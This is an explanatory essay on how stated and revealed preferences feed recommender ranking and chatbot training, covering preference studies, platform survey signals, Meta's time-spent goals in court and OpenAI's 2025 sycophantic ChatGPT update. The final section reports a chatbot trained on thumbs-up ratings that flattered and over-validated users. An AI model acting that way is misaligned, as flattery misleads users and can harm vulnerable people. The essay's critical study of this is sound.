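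People can also overstate their interest in something to look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave 20 young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, based on how much similar content they would like in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable news sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage significantly more with the reliable ones.

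The instructions may have produced part of this gap. Kim and colleagues told participants to react instinctively while a timer ran, and then asked them to think about an ideal. They also left out four people who showed no gap, because they were studying how people explain the gap, not how common it is.

To reduce the pressure to look good, Kim and colleagues had participants build a feed for a fictional person. These feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. But people who choose news for someone else may pick what they think that person ought to read, so this method may replace one social pressure with another.

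### Plans made in advance

People can also answer honestly and still want something else when the time comes. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman studied the customers of an online DVD rental service. Customers took longer to return films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. A survey on the day a customer ordered a documentary would have recorded a sincere wish to see it, while a survey on a later evening, when the customer was tired, might have recorded a wish for an action film.

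A user who puts off watching a demanding film may still have wanted to see it, because such a film may suit fewer evenings. But the delay means that the answer to "what do you want to see?" depends on how far ahead the user is thinking, so a company can influence the result by choosing when to ask.

### What people call important and what they reward

Suppose a woman says in a survey that she wants an AI assistant to be factual, then rates the longest answers highest. She may not realise that length sways her. Or perhaps longer answers seem more factual to her, in which case she correctly described what she wanted.

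Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to separate such explanations in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper from October 2026. They reanalysed PRISM, the public dataset from late 2023 that PRISM-X later followed up. PRISM participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. Each then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

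Several sliders had averages close to the maximum, such as 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality. Respondents can rate everything as important without having to give anything up. Chen and colleagues therefore looked mainly at relative priorities, meaning how far a person placed each attribute above or below their own average.

They compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Otherwise, a generous rater or an easy question could make some feature of the answers look more popular than it was. In simplified form, their model is:

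Rating = conversation constant + Σ (weightₖ × featureₖ) + model effect + position effect + error

weightₖ = βₖ + γₖ × stated importance of attribute k

Here βₖ is how much people in general reward a feature, and γₖ is how much more they reward it if they called the corresponding attribute important. If people's stated priorities matched their ratings, γₖ would be positive.

Length, which the survey had never asked about, had the largest β. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the prompt went with a rating 3.69 points higher, while the same increase in refusals and disclaimers went with a rating 2.14 points lower. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

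Whether stated priorities agreed with ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each attribute. They tried three methods:

| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Mean γ, tested alone | Mean γ, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts numbers and capitalised words in the answer | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Combines twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict which answers people perceive as factual | 0.42 | 0.33 |
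| Profile | Uses other participants' judgements of how factual the model's answers were | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People's stated priorities had no detectable connection with their ratings when Chen and colleagues used text proxies, but a clear one when they used profiles. For example, people who gave factuality a high priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. When the researchers matched each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06, which suggests that people were not just rewarding models that were good at everything.

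The text proxies may have failed because they were poor measures. Cautious phrases had almost no relation to whether people perceived an answer as safe, and counts of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to whether they perceived it as factual. People did perceive longer answers as more factual, so the woman in the example could be right that she wants facts and still favour longer answers.

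The profiles average the judgements of many people, so they contain less noise, an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. The profiles for different attributes were also strongly correlated across the 21 models. Chen and colleagues added the comparison of the three measures after writing their analysis plan, and the test they had planned, which used the text proxies, found no significant link.

A company could therefore use the same data to support opposite claims. It could report the results from the text proxies to dismiss what users say, or those from the profiles to justify relying on it. Neither result means much unless the company also explains how it measured the attributes.

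### "Shorter, please"

Concrete requests predicted ratings better. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in the free-form comments participants could leave after each conversation. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. In their model, the weight on length drops by 6.16 points for someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56. When Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations, the drop was 3.50.

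These figures are rough because the rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged were false alarms. The comparison also puts the sliders at some disadvantage, since none of them covered length. Chen and colleagues propose a fairer experiment in which researchers would ask people about the same properties in both abstract and concrete terms before showing them any answers.

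Even so, the finding is a reason to believe users who ask for shorter answers, even though Clarity's chief executive claims that most of them prefer detail.

Personal information barely helped predict which answers people would prefer. A basic model without it ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the requests from a person's other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other kind of personal information produced a larger gain. The importance sliders gave no detectable improvement. A more flexible model, also without personal information, was 1.11 points more accurate than the basic one.

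This does not mean everyone wants the same thing. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but half of them had held no more than six conversations, which is too few to measure one person's taste. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A company that claims its product adapts to each user after a few ratings should therefore show that it beats a well-made version that is the same for everyone.

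PRISM-X tested that comparison on people. Kirk and colleagues took a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and trained one version on all the PRISM ratings pooled and another that also learned from each person's own ratings. In September 2025, the 530 returning participants compared these two versions with the original model and with one given a written description of the user, without knowing which was which.

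After the first reply, participants preferred the individually tuned version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the one with the written description in 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned version 5.78 points out of 100 above the original but only 1.46 points above the pooled version, so most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked.

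The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against stated preferences. Some contained only demographic details such as age and employment, and the models given them wrote shorter answers, which accounts for much of the poor result.

When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But stable general preferences aren't necessarily a good guide to specific cases. Ratings of specific conversations had a different weakness, because participants rated more sycophantic answers higher, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. These ratings are also survey responses, and people can honestly give flattery a high rating.

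### Written instructions against past choices

If people find it hard to describe what they want, an assistant might serve them better by learning from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with lotteries, where a good description should be possible. The 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar cases. The participants' bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write carefully. They then chose for themselves from 13 new pairs.

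Ellis and Huang gave one agent each person's 13 earlier choices and another agent the person's written instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65%, so the instructions improved accuracy about two-thirds as much as the 13 choices did. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

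The weakness seems to lie in how people write, not in written language itself. When Claude wrote a description based on a person's 13 choices, an agent using that description predicted 73% of the new decisions. Claude's descriptions were over six times as long as the human ones. People also couldn't tell which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly different from chance.

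Choices did not work better for everyone. The agent with the instructions did better for 28% of participants, and the two agents tied for another 27%.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, found a larger gap in a more realistic setting. They worked with computer scientists who used a research agent, a system that reads papers and writes a report in answer to a question. Before writing, the agent proposes actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticks the ones they want. After several weeks of use, 18 of the researchers wrote new questions, and a model proposed actions using different kinds of information about them:

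| What the model used | Share of proposed actions that users selected |
|---|---|
| The question and the user's past selections | 0.857 |
| The question alone | 0.817 |
| The question and five rules the user had written | 0.741 |
| The question and research papers reflecting the user's interests | 0.682 |

The model did better with no personal information than with the stated rules, so the rules seem to have misled it. The gap between 0.857 with past choices and 0.741 with stated rules therefore overstates how much past choices helped. They improved on the question alone by only 4 percentage points. Users were also choosing from a list of proposals, and these figures don't measure whether the finished reports would have been more useful to them.

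### Is predicting choices the right test?

Both studies score a method by how well it matches people's later choices. This is a sensible test if the choices are sound, but a company can't use it to show that choices are better evidence than words, because the test already assumes this. For the man who set a timer and then switched it off, an agent trained on his viewing history would correctly predict that he would keep watching videos. An agent that followed his instructions would predict that he would stop, and so would score worse.

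Lotteries can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a person prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, the person should pick the same prize both times, but many people switch. Ellis and Huang counted each participant's reversals and found no significant difference between the two agents for participants with none. The advantage of the agent trained on choices grew by about 1.5 percentage points with each additional reversal.

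Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But if the reversals are mistakes, the agent is partly learning to repeat them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Ellis and Huang also acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when social desirability or a bias towards the present makes stated and revealed preferences differ.

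Some of their evidence doesn't depend on how we interpret the reversals. On the easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher expected payoff, the agent with past choices matched people's decisions 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the agent with instructions. Few people would call those decisions mistakes, so at least some of the instructions didn't convey what their writers wanted.

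*DRACULA* blurs the line between stated and revealed preferences. Users ticked proposed actions on a checklist and gave reasons. Each tick was a choice, but it was also an answer to the question "do you want this in your report?", and it has little in common with staying on a feed because the next video has started. The result therefore agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding on requests for shorter answers, that a preference about a specific case can be more useful than a general rule. It does not support treating clicks or time spent as better evidence than considered answers.

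Specific choices also change over time. Five months after the first round, 18 users of the research agent looked again at some of their old questions and only partly repeated their selections. One user had asked for definitions of fall detection because they suited the intended audience, but later rejected them because the user already knew what a fall was. Users' later answers predicted their original selections about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 did with access to their history. A company whose model can't predict such choices might wrongly conclude that users don't know what they want, when they have only changed what they are doing.

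### Which questions hold up best

The best-supported questions are about something specific the user can see. "Do you want shorter answers?" is easier to connect to a product's behaviour than "Do you value quality?", and a user who has just read several answers knows what the question refers to. For a research report, asking users which of several proposed sections to include works better than asking them for five rules about the ideal report.

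When a product does need a general description of what someone wants, it could draft one from their past choices and let them correct it. The descriptions Claude wrote in Ellis and Huang's experiment suggest this could work. However, GPT-5.4's drafts did no better than people's own instructions, and participants couldn't correct the drafts. Correction would matter most where past choices include habits the person wants to break.

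Users also seem to prefer being asked what they want. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of personalisation methods that used their explicit preferences or judgements at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that inferred what they wanted from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. They recognised that inference could be useful but were less comfortable with it.

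To test a claim that users prefer its product to one built for engagement, a company could let people use both without telling them which is which, then ask which they want to keep. The evidence would be better if people had to keep using the one they chose. The company should also ask again some weeks later, since people's first impressions favour long, flattering responses. PRISM-X used a blind comparison, but it required participants to talk to the models for only two minutes in each trial, so their answers can't reflect what they would have learned from a month of use.

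## How developers turn clicks, return visits and surveys into a measure of value

Whatever a company thinks of clicks and surveys, its feed has to put a long list of candidate items in order every time someone opens the app. Platforms usually give each item a score and show the highest-scoring items first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the standard score as a weighted sum:

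Score(user, item) = Σ wₖ × fₖ(user, item)

Each f is usually the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, such as clicking, commenting or sharing. The weight w is how much that action counts. Some terms depend only on the item, such as the probability that it breaks the platform's rules.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to put a heated argument about parking or a guide to fixing a dripping tap at the top of a user's feed. For each post, it predicts whether the user will click, whether they will comment, and whether they would answer yes to the survey question "Was this worth your time?"

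| Post | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking argument | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tap guide | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

If a click has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and the survey answer 0, the argument scores 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 and the guide scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Raising the survey weight to 2 adds 0.40 to the argument and 1.20 to the guide, so the guide ranks first with 1.50 to the argument's 1.20. The guide ranks first only when the survey weight is above 1.25. With a weight of 1, the company could truthfully announce that survey answers count in its ranking, but the argument would still rank first with 1.00 to the guide's 0.90.

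Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper came out of a one-day workshop for academics and people from seven large platforms. Much of it rests on unnamed platforms' experience, which outsiders can't check, but it lists the public evidence separately.

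Carroll and colleagues added a term to the score for how well an item fits a plain-language request, such as "Never recommend me war movies". In their study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, this improved users' satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. Adding the new term to the old score worked worse than ranking the films by each score separately and combining the ranks. They suspect this was because the two scores were spread very differently between 0 and 1. A company that published its weights would therefore also have to publish the typical range of each signal before anyone could tell how much that signal mattered.

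### Survey answers from people who never took the survey

A platform can log every click, but it can survey people about only a small fraction of the posts they see. It uses their answers to train a model that predicts how a person would answer about other posts, based on information about the post, the person and their engagement. The prediction goes into the score in the same way as a predicted click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items.

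Cunningham and colleagues point out that these surveys have a clear advantage over clicks because a platform can choose at random which posts to ask about, whereas a small share of users produces most of the clicks and comments.

A company that claims to rank by what users tell it is mostly ranking by predictions of what they would say, and these predictions can be poor. One platform reported that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. Squaring this gives 0.04, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions could still improve the average post across a very large number of feeds, but they are weak evidence of what one person would think of one post.

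Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Several workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. Platforms have also tested different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could use this method to find a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial change. According to former employees, Facebook picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. When a company chooses a question this way, the answers agree with its own idea of quality partly because of how it chose the question.

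### YouTube's and Meta's surveys

YouTube published one of the fuller accounts of such a system in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. The post explains that the company ranked videos by clicks until it found that people often clicked on a video and didn't watch it. In 2012, it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it concluded that not all watch time was equal, because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it.

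YouTube therefore introduced "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent watching it only if they give it four or five. If the man who watched videos in bed for an hour gave five stars to videos totalling ten minutes and three stars to the rest, his valued watchtime would be ten minutes. But if he rated as generously as the workshop participants said people usually do, nearly the whole hour would count. Perhaps for this reason, YouTube has also used a survey with mostly superlative options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

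YouTube uses a model to predict ratings for viewers who didn't give one. It tests the model on answers kept out of the training data, but its post doesn't give an accuracy figure. The post also doesn't explain how much weight the predicted ratings get, or what YouTube does when a change raises valued watchtime but lowers total watchtime. The 20% fall in views shows that YouTube once accepted a large short-term loss on one measure of engagement, but it did so in favor of another.

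YouTube also has aims other than satisfaction. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube says it doesn't want to recommend such videos. It uses human evaluators and medical experts to identify them, and their judgements can override both clicks and surveys.

YouTube director Todd Beaupré still described the system in these terms in a 2025 interview covered by Search Engine Journal, saying the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. PPC Land reports that he has also said the weight given to each signal differs between people, and even for the same person at different times. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike may matter more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

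Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described models that predict whether users would call a post "worth your time" or "inspirational". According to leaked company documents, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another leaked document, from 2022, describes a model trained on people clicking the X in the corner of a post. Ranking with this model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10%. These experiments show that survey answers and negative feedback can change what people see, but not how much weight Meta gives either one today.

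X calls a similar goal "unregretted user-seconds". Its servers can count the seconds, but X would need surveys or some other signal to learn whether users regretted them.

### Inferring value from one strong signal

A developer can treat value as hidden and estimate it from behaviour instead of choosing weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt did this at Twitter, now X, for the notifications its algorithm sent users, in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020). They assume that each notification either has value for the recipient or doesn't, and estimate the probability that it does, given everything the recipient did with it.

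Estimating value from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. Milli and colleagues make an assumption about one behaviour, which they call the anchor. Their anchor is clicking "See less often" on a Twitter notification, and they assume that users never do this to a notification they value.

A simplified example shows how "See less often" clicks can be used to estimate what other behaviors imply about value. Suppose half of all notifications have value, and people click "See less often" on 2% of the total. If all those clicks fall on the worthless half, the rate there is 4%. Now suppose the rate is only 0.2% among notifications that led to a retweet. If people also click "See less often" on 4% of the worthless notifications in this group, those notifications make up 0.2 ÷ 4 = 5% of it, so a notification that led to a retweet has a 95% probability of having value.

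The same calculation can fail for clicks. People often open a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it, so "See less often" may be more common after a click. If people chose it after 5% of clicks, the calculation would imply that 125% of the clicked notifications were worthless.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. Their simplest model gave negative probabilities of value for most behaviours, which they replaced with zero. A better model still put the probability after a click at 0.316, below the starting value of 0.5, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. The estimates became plausible only when the researchers allowed for people clicking or opening a notification before asking to see less:

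| What the user did | Estimated probability of value |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 |
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.685 |
| Watched the video | 0.772 |
| Followed a link | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.932 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.948 |

The model can also account for combinations of behaviours, which a weighted sum can't easily do. Its estimate was 0.906 when someone opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time in the app, but only 0.641 when they clicked it inside the app and stayed as long, since they were already there and may have stayed for something else.

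All these numbers depend on assumptions about the anchor:

- "See less often" has to carry information about value whatever else the user did.
- It has to come last, so that it does not itself cause any of the other logged behaviours.
- It has to mean the same thing whether or not the user opened the notification first.

Milli and colleagues also needed a rough estimate of how people treat notifications they value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen, assuming that none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones had value. They warn that if the algorithm had been optimised for clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value. The measure could then partly reflect engagement, which it is supposed to replace.

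The choice of anchor also limits what the method can detect. People click "See less often" when they know something annoys them. Someone who can't stop watching a feed may never click it, and the model would count their long stay as strong evidence of value. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a single-digit percentage of users use ranking controls other than following accounts.

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data and tested it only by checking whether the results made sense, such as whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They chose not to judge it by engagement because it is meant to measure something different. They suggest comparing it with surveys about what people value, and watching whether more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by it. Without such checks, the table is more a well-organised set of assumptions about value than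 a measurement of it.

### Why short tests mislead

Once developers have a new score, they run an A/B test to decide whether to use it. The measure in that test may be quite different from the one in the score. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can be said to "maximise" something:

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | Which items a user sees | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
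| Launch test, usually 1–2 weeks | Whether a change ships | Changes in clicks, views and quality |
| Holdout, usually 6–12 months | Whether a team met its goals | Changes in views, daily users and quality |
| Top-line goal | How the team or company is doing | Daily users, revenue, prevalence of rule-breaking content |

A feed could rank posts partly by predicted survey answers while its managers ship only the changes that increase views. Over time, the weight given to those predictions would settle at whatever level produced the most views.

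A holdout is a group of users who don't get new features for months or years, so that the company can compare them with everyone else. This comparison can reveal changes in how many people leave that short tests miss. Suppose a new ranking makes people spend 2% more time per day but raises the share who quit each month from 1% to 1.3%. After two weeks, total time is up by about 1.8%. The gain disappears after about six and a half months, and by the end of a year total time is 1.6% lower than it would have been without the new ranking.

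Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking, including those that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above the level of a comparison group. A company that relied on two-week tests would have made the wrong decision both times, even if it cared only about activity.

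Retention changes slowly, so companies look for earlier signals that predict it. The workshop participants generally found that effort by users predicted retention. Long comments were a better predictor than short ones, and bookmarks and new follows were also informative. Netflix likewise looks for proxies for long-term satisfaction. Estimating which weights on these signals maximise retention is difficult. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Data from ordinary use are more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that nobody can fully correct for.

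Holdouts measure effects on viewers but miss effects on people who post, who may start making different videos when the ranking changes. If the company compares only activity, even a two-year holdout can't show whether the extra visits benefited people.

### Do other signals improve retention?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But the normal feeds in such experiments also use quality scores and many other signals, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement predictions alone.

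They also believe that adding quality measures often increases long-term retention, and the Facebook and YouTube experiments support this. In the abstract, they say that surveys about individual items can increase retention further, but their evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the body of the paper, they say that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys did not, and that they know of no clear public evidence. A company that says asking users what they want is also good for business may be right, but the public can't yet check that claim.

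Ranking changes seldom have much effect on broader measures such as satisfaction and well-being. In 2018, Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" a central goal of its feed. The share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher than in a holdout group, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts such outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They caution against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being, because these experiments miss some effects on society and on particular groups. Still, the results make it hard for a company to claim that a new ranking formula made its users happier.

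Companies can also let people set their own preferences, but defaults affect what people choose, as they did with the retirement plans. A 2021 Meta document compared two ways of offering users the option to hide like counts. It found that 0.72% of users hid the counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

### Time-spent goals in court

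Documents about launch decisions and team goals rarely become public, but US trials revealed some of Meta's in 2026. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles, Tennessee and Oakland accused Meta of designing its apps to be addictive to young people, which the company denied.

Meta used to set goals for the time users spent on its products. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) cites a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave a 12% increase in time spent as his goal for the following year. *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the states in Oakland quoted a 2016 email describing "teen time spent" as the overall company goal for Instagram. In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said that time had been one of the major engagement goals, and that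 Meta had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017.

In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that he did not give Instagram's teams goals for increasing the time people spend. At a trial in Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted him with internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable.

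A milestone of 46 minutes might be a forecast rather than a goal, but it would matter more if Meta judged its staff or product changes by it. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that most of the documents on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, but that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, used the measure in a performance review in 2022. Mosseri wrote that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". If the report is accurate, Instagram's most senior manager still counted time as a measure of success five years after the change Zuckerberg described.

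According to MLex (2026), Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told the Tennessee jury in August that the app's algorithm is "not tuned to maximize time spent" but to "drive value for people". She argued that Meta has little reason to prolong a visit, because it shows fewer and staler ads as a session goes on. But a half-hour session can earn less per minute than a short one and still earn more in total. If fresh ads at the start of a visit are the most valuable, Meta also has a reason to want people to come back often.

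These statements can all be true because they concern different levels of the company's decisions. Lyons was describing the ranking score and Zuckerberg was describing team goals, while the company used the milestones to track its overall progress. A reader may take "we don't optimise for time" to cover all of these, as well as launch tests, which none of the three statements describes.

Meta has responded to the lawsuits by saying that the plaintiffs' lawyers use "cherry-picked quotes" to present a misleading picture, and that it has made real changes to protect teenagers, such as accounts with built-in restrictions. The complaint about selection is partly fair, since lawyers choose documents that help their case, and a few emails can't show how a large company usually makes decisions. Meta could address this problem by releasing a fuller set of documents.

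The courts haven't settled the question either. In March, the Los Angeles jury concluded that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had deliberately built addictive products, and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta appealed in July. In August, it agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, ending the Oakland trial, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement doesn't establish what Meta optimised its ranking or launch decisions for.

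Zuckerberg's defence rests on what he called a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them. When Lanier asked whether people might also use something more because they are addicted to it, he said that could be true but he didn't think it applied here. Meta's own retention figures show why the assumption needs testing. In an internal presentation described by Luciano-Adams, people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. If return visits reliably measured value, Facebook would have served those who joined at 11 far better than those who joined at 20, although Instagram, which Meta also owns, did not officially allow anyone under 13.

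## What happened when chatbots were trained and selected on user approval

A feed can only reorder other people's posts, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it on user approval changes what it tells users. OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT this way in the spring of 2025 and withdrew it within days, even though test users had liked it.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT after the underlying model has learned to predict text. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative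 weights shape the model's behavior.

Users aren't present during this training, so a developer has to estimate how they would react. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on past answers and users' reactions to them, then use it to predict the reaction to any new answer. A feed similarly predicts survey answers, but it applies its predictions to a fixed set of posts. Reinforcement learning can push a chatbot towards any text that scores highly, even if it does so for reasons nobody intended.

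A thumbs-up is weak evidence of what a person wants. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to leave her sister out of her wedding, and it tells her she did what was best for her. She feels relieved and taps the thumbs-up. The tap isn't a considered statement of what she wants from advice, because nobody has asked her that and she hasn't spoken to her sister yet. She also gave up nothing for the answer, unlike a shopper who pays for something. Choosing the better of two answers would at least have required her to reject one, but she would still have chosen before acting on either.

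Raters also tend to reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier research in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences, possibly because those preferences favoured agreeable answers.

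### The update that won its tests

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for its product team, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

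OpenAI's engineers were then preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account also says that test users seemed to like the model. It lists "usage patterns" among what the company's A/B tests measure, but gives no result for return visits.

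HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the objection was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

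According to both accounts, OpenAI then chose to rely on its good A/B results despite its testers' doubts. It had no launch test for sycophancy that might have settled the question, although its Model Spec already included an instruction for models to avoid sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

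That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Withdrawing HH therefore reduced the sycophancy but didn't eliminate it.

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. The Times gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Training HH again without the thumbs-up reward and comparing the two versions would test the effect of the ratings directly, but OpenAI's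 post reports no such comparison. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but the case doesn't show how much.

### Why the A/B test missed the problem

OpenAI trained HH partly on user approval and then tested it by measuring user approval. If a model learns to get thumbs-ups through flattery, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record the flattery as an improvement. Return visits would not be an independent check if people also came back to be flattered.

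The A/B test also measured averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put these groups at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. But if an update harmed only groups this small, the average rating in a small test would hardly change, and might even rise if the people harmed liked the answers.

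The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so these cases can't be attributed to that version alone. Without a comparison group, they also don't measure how much harm ChatGPT caused, but they are a reason to look for harm that doesn't show up in ratings.

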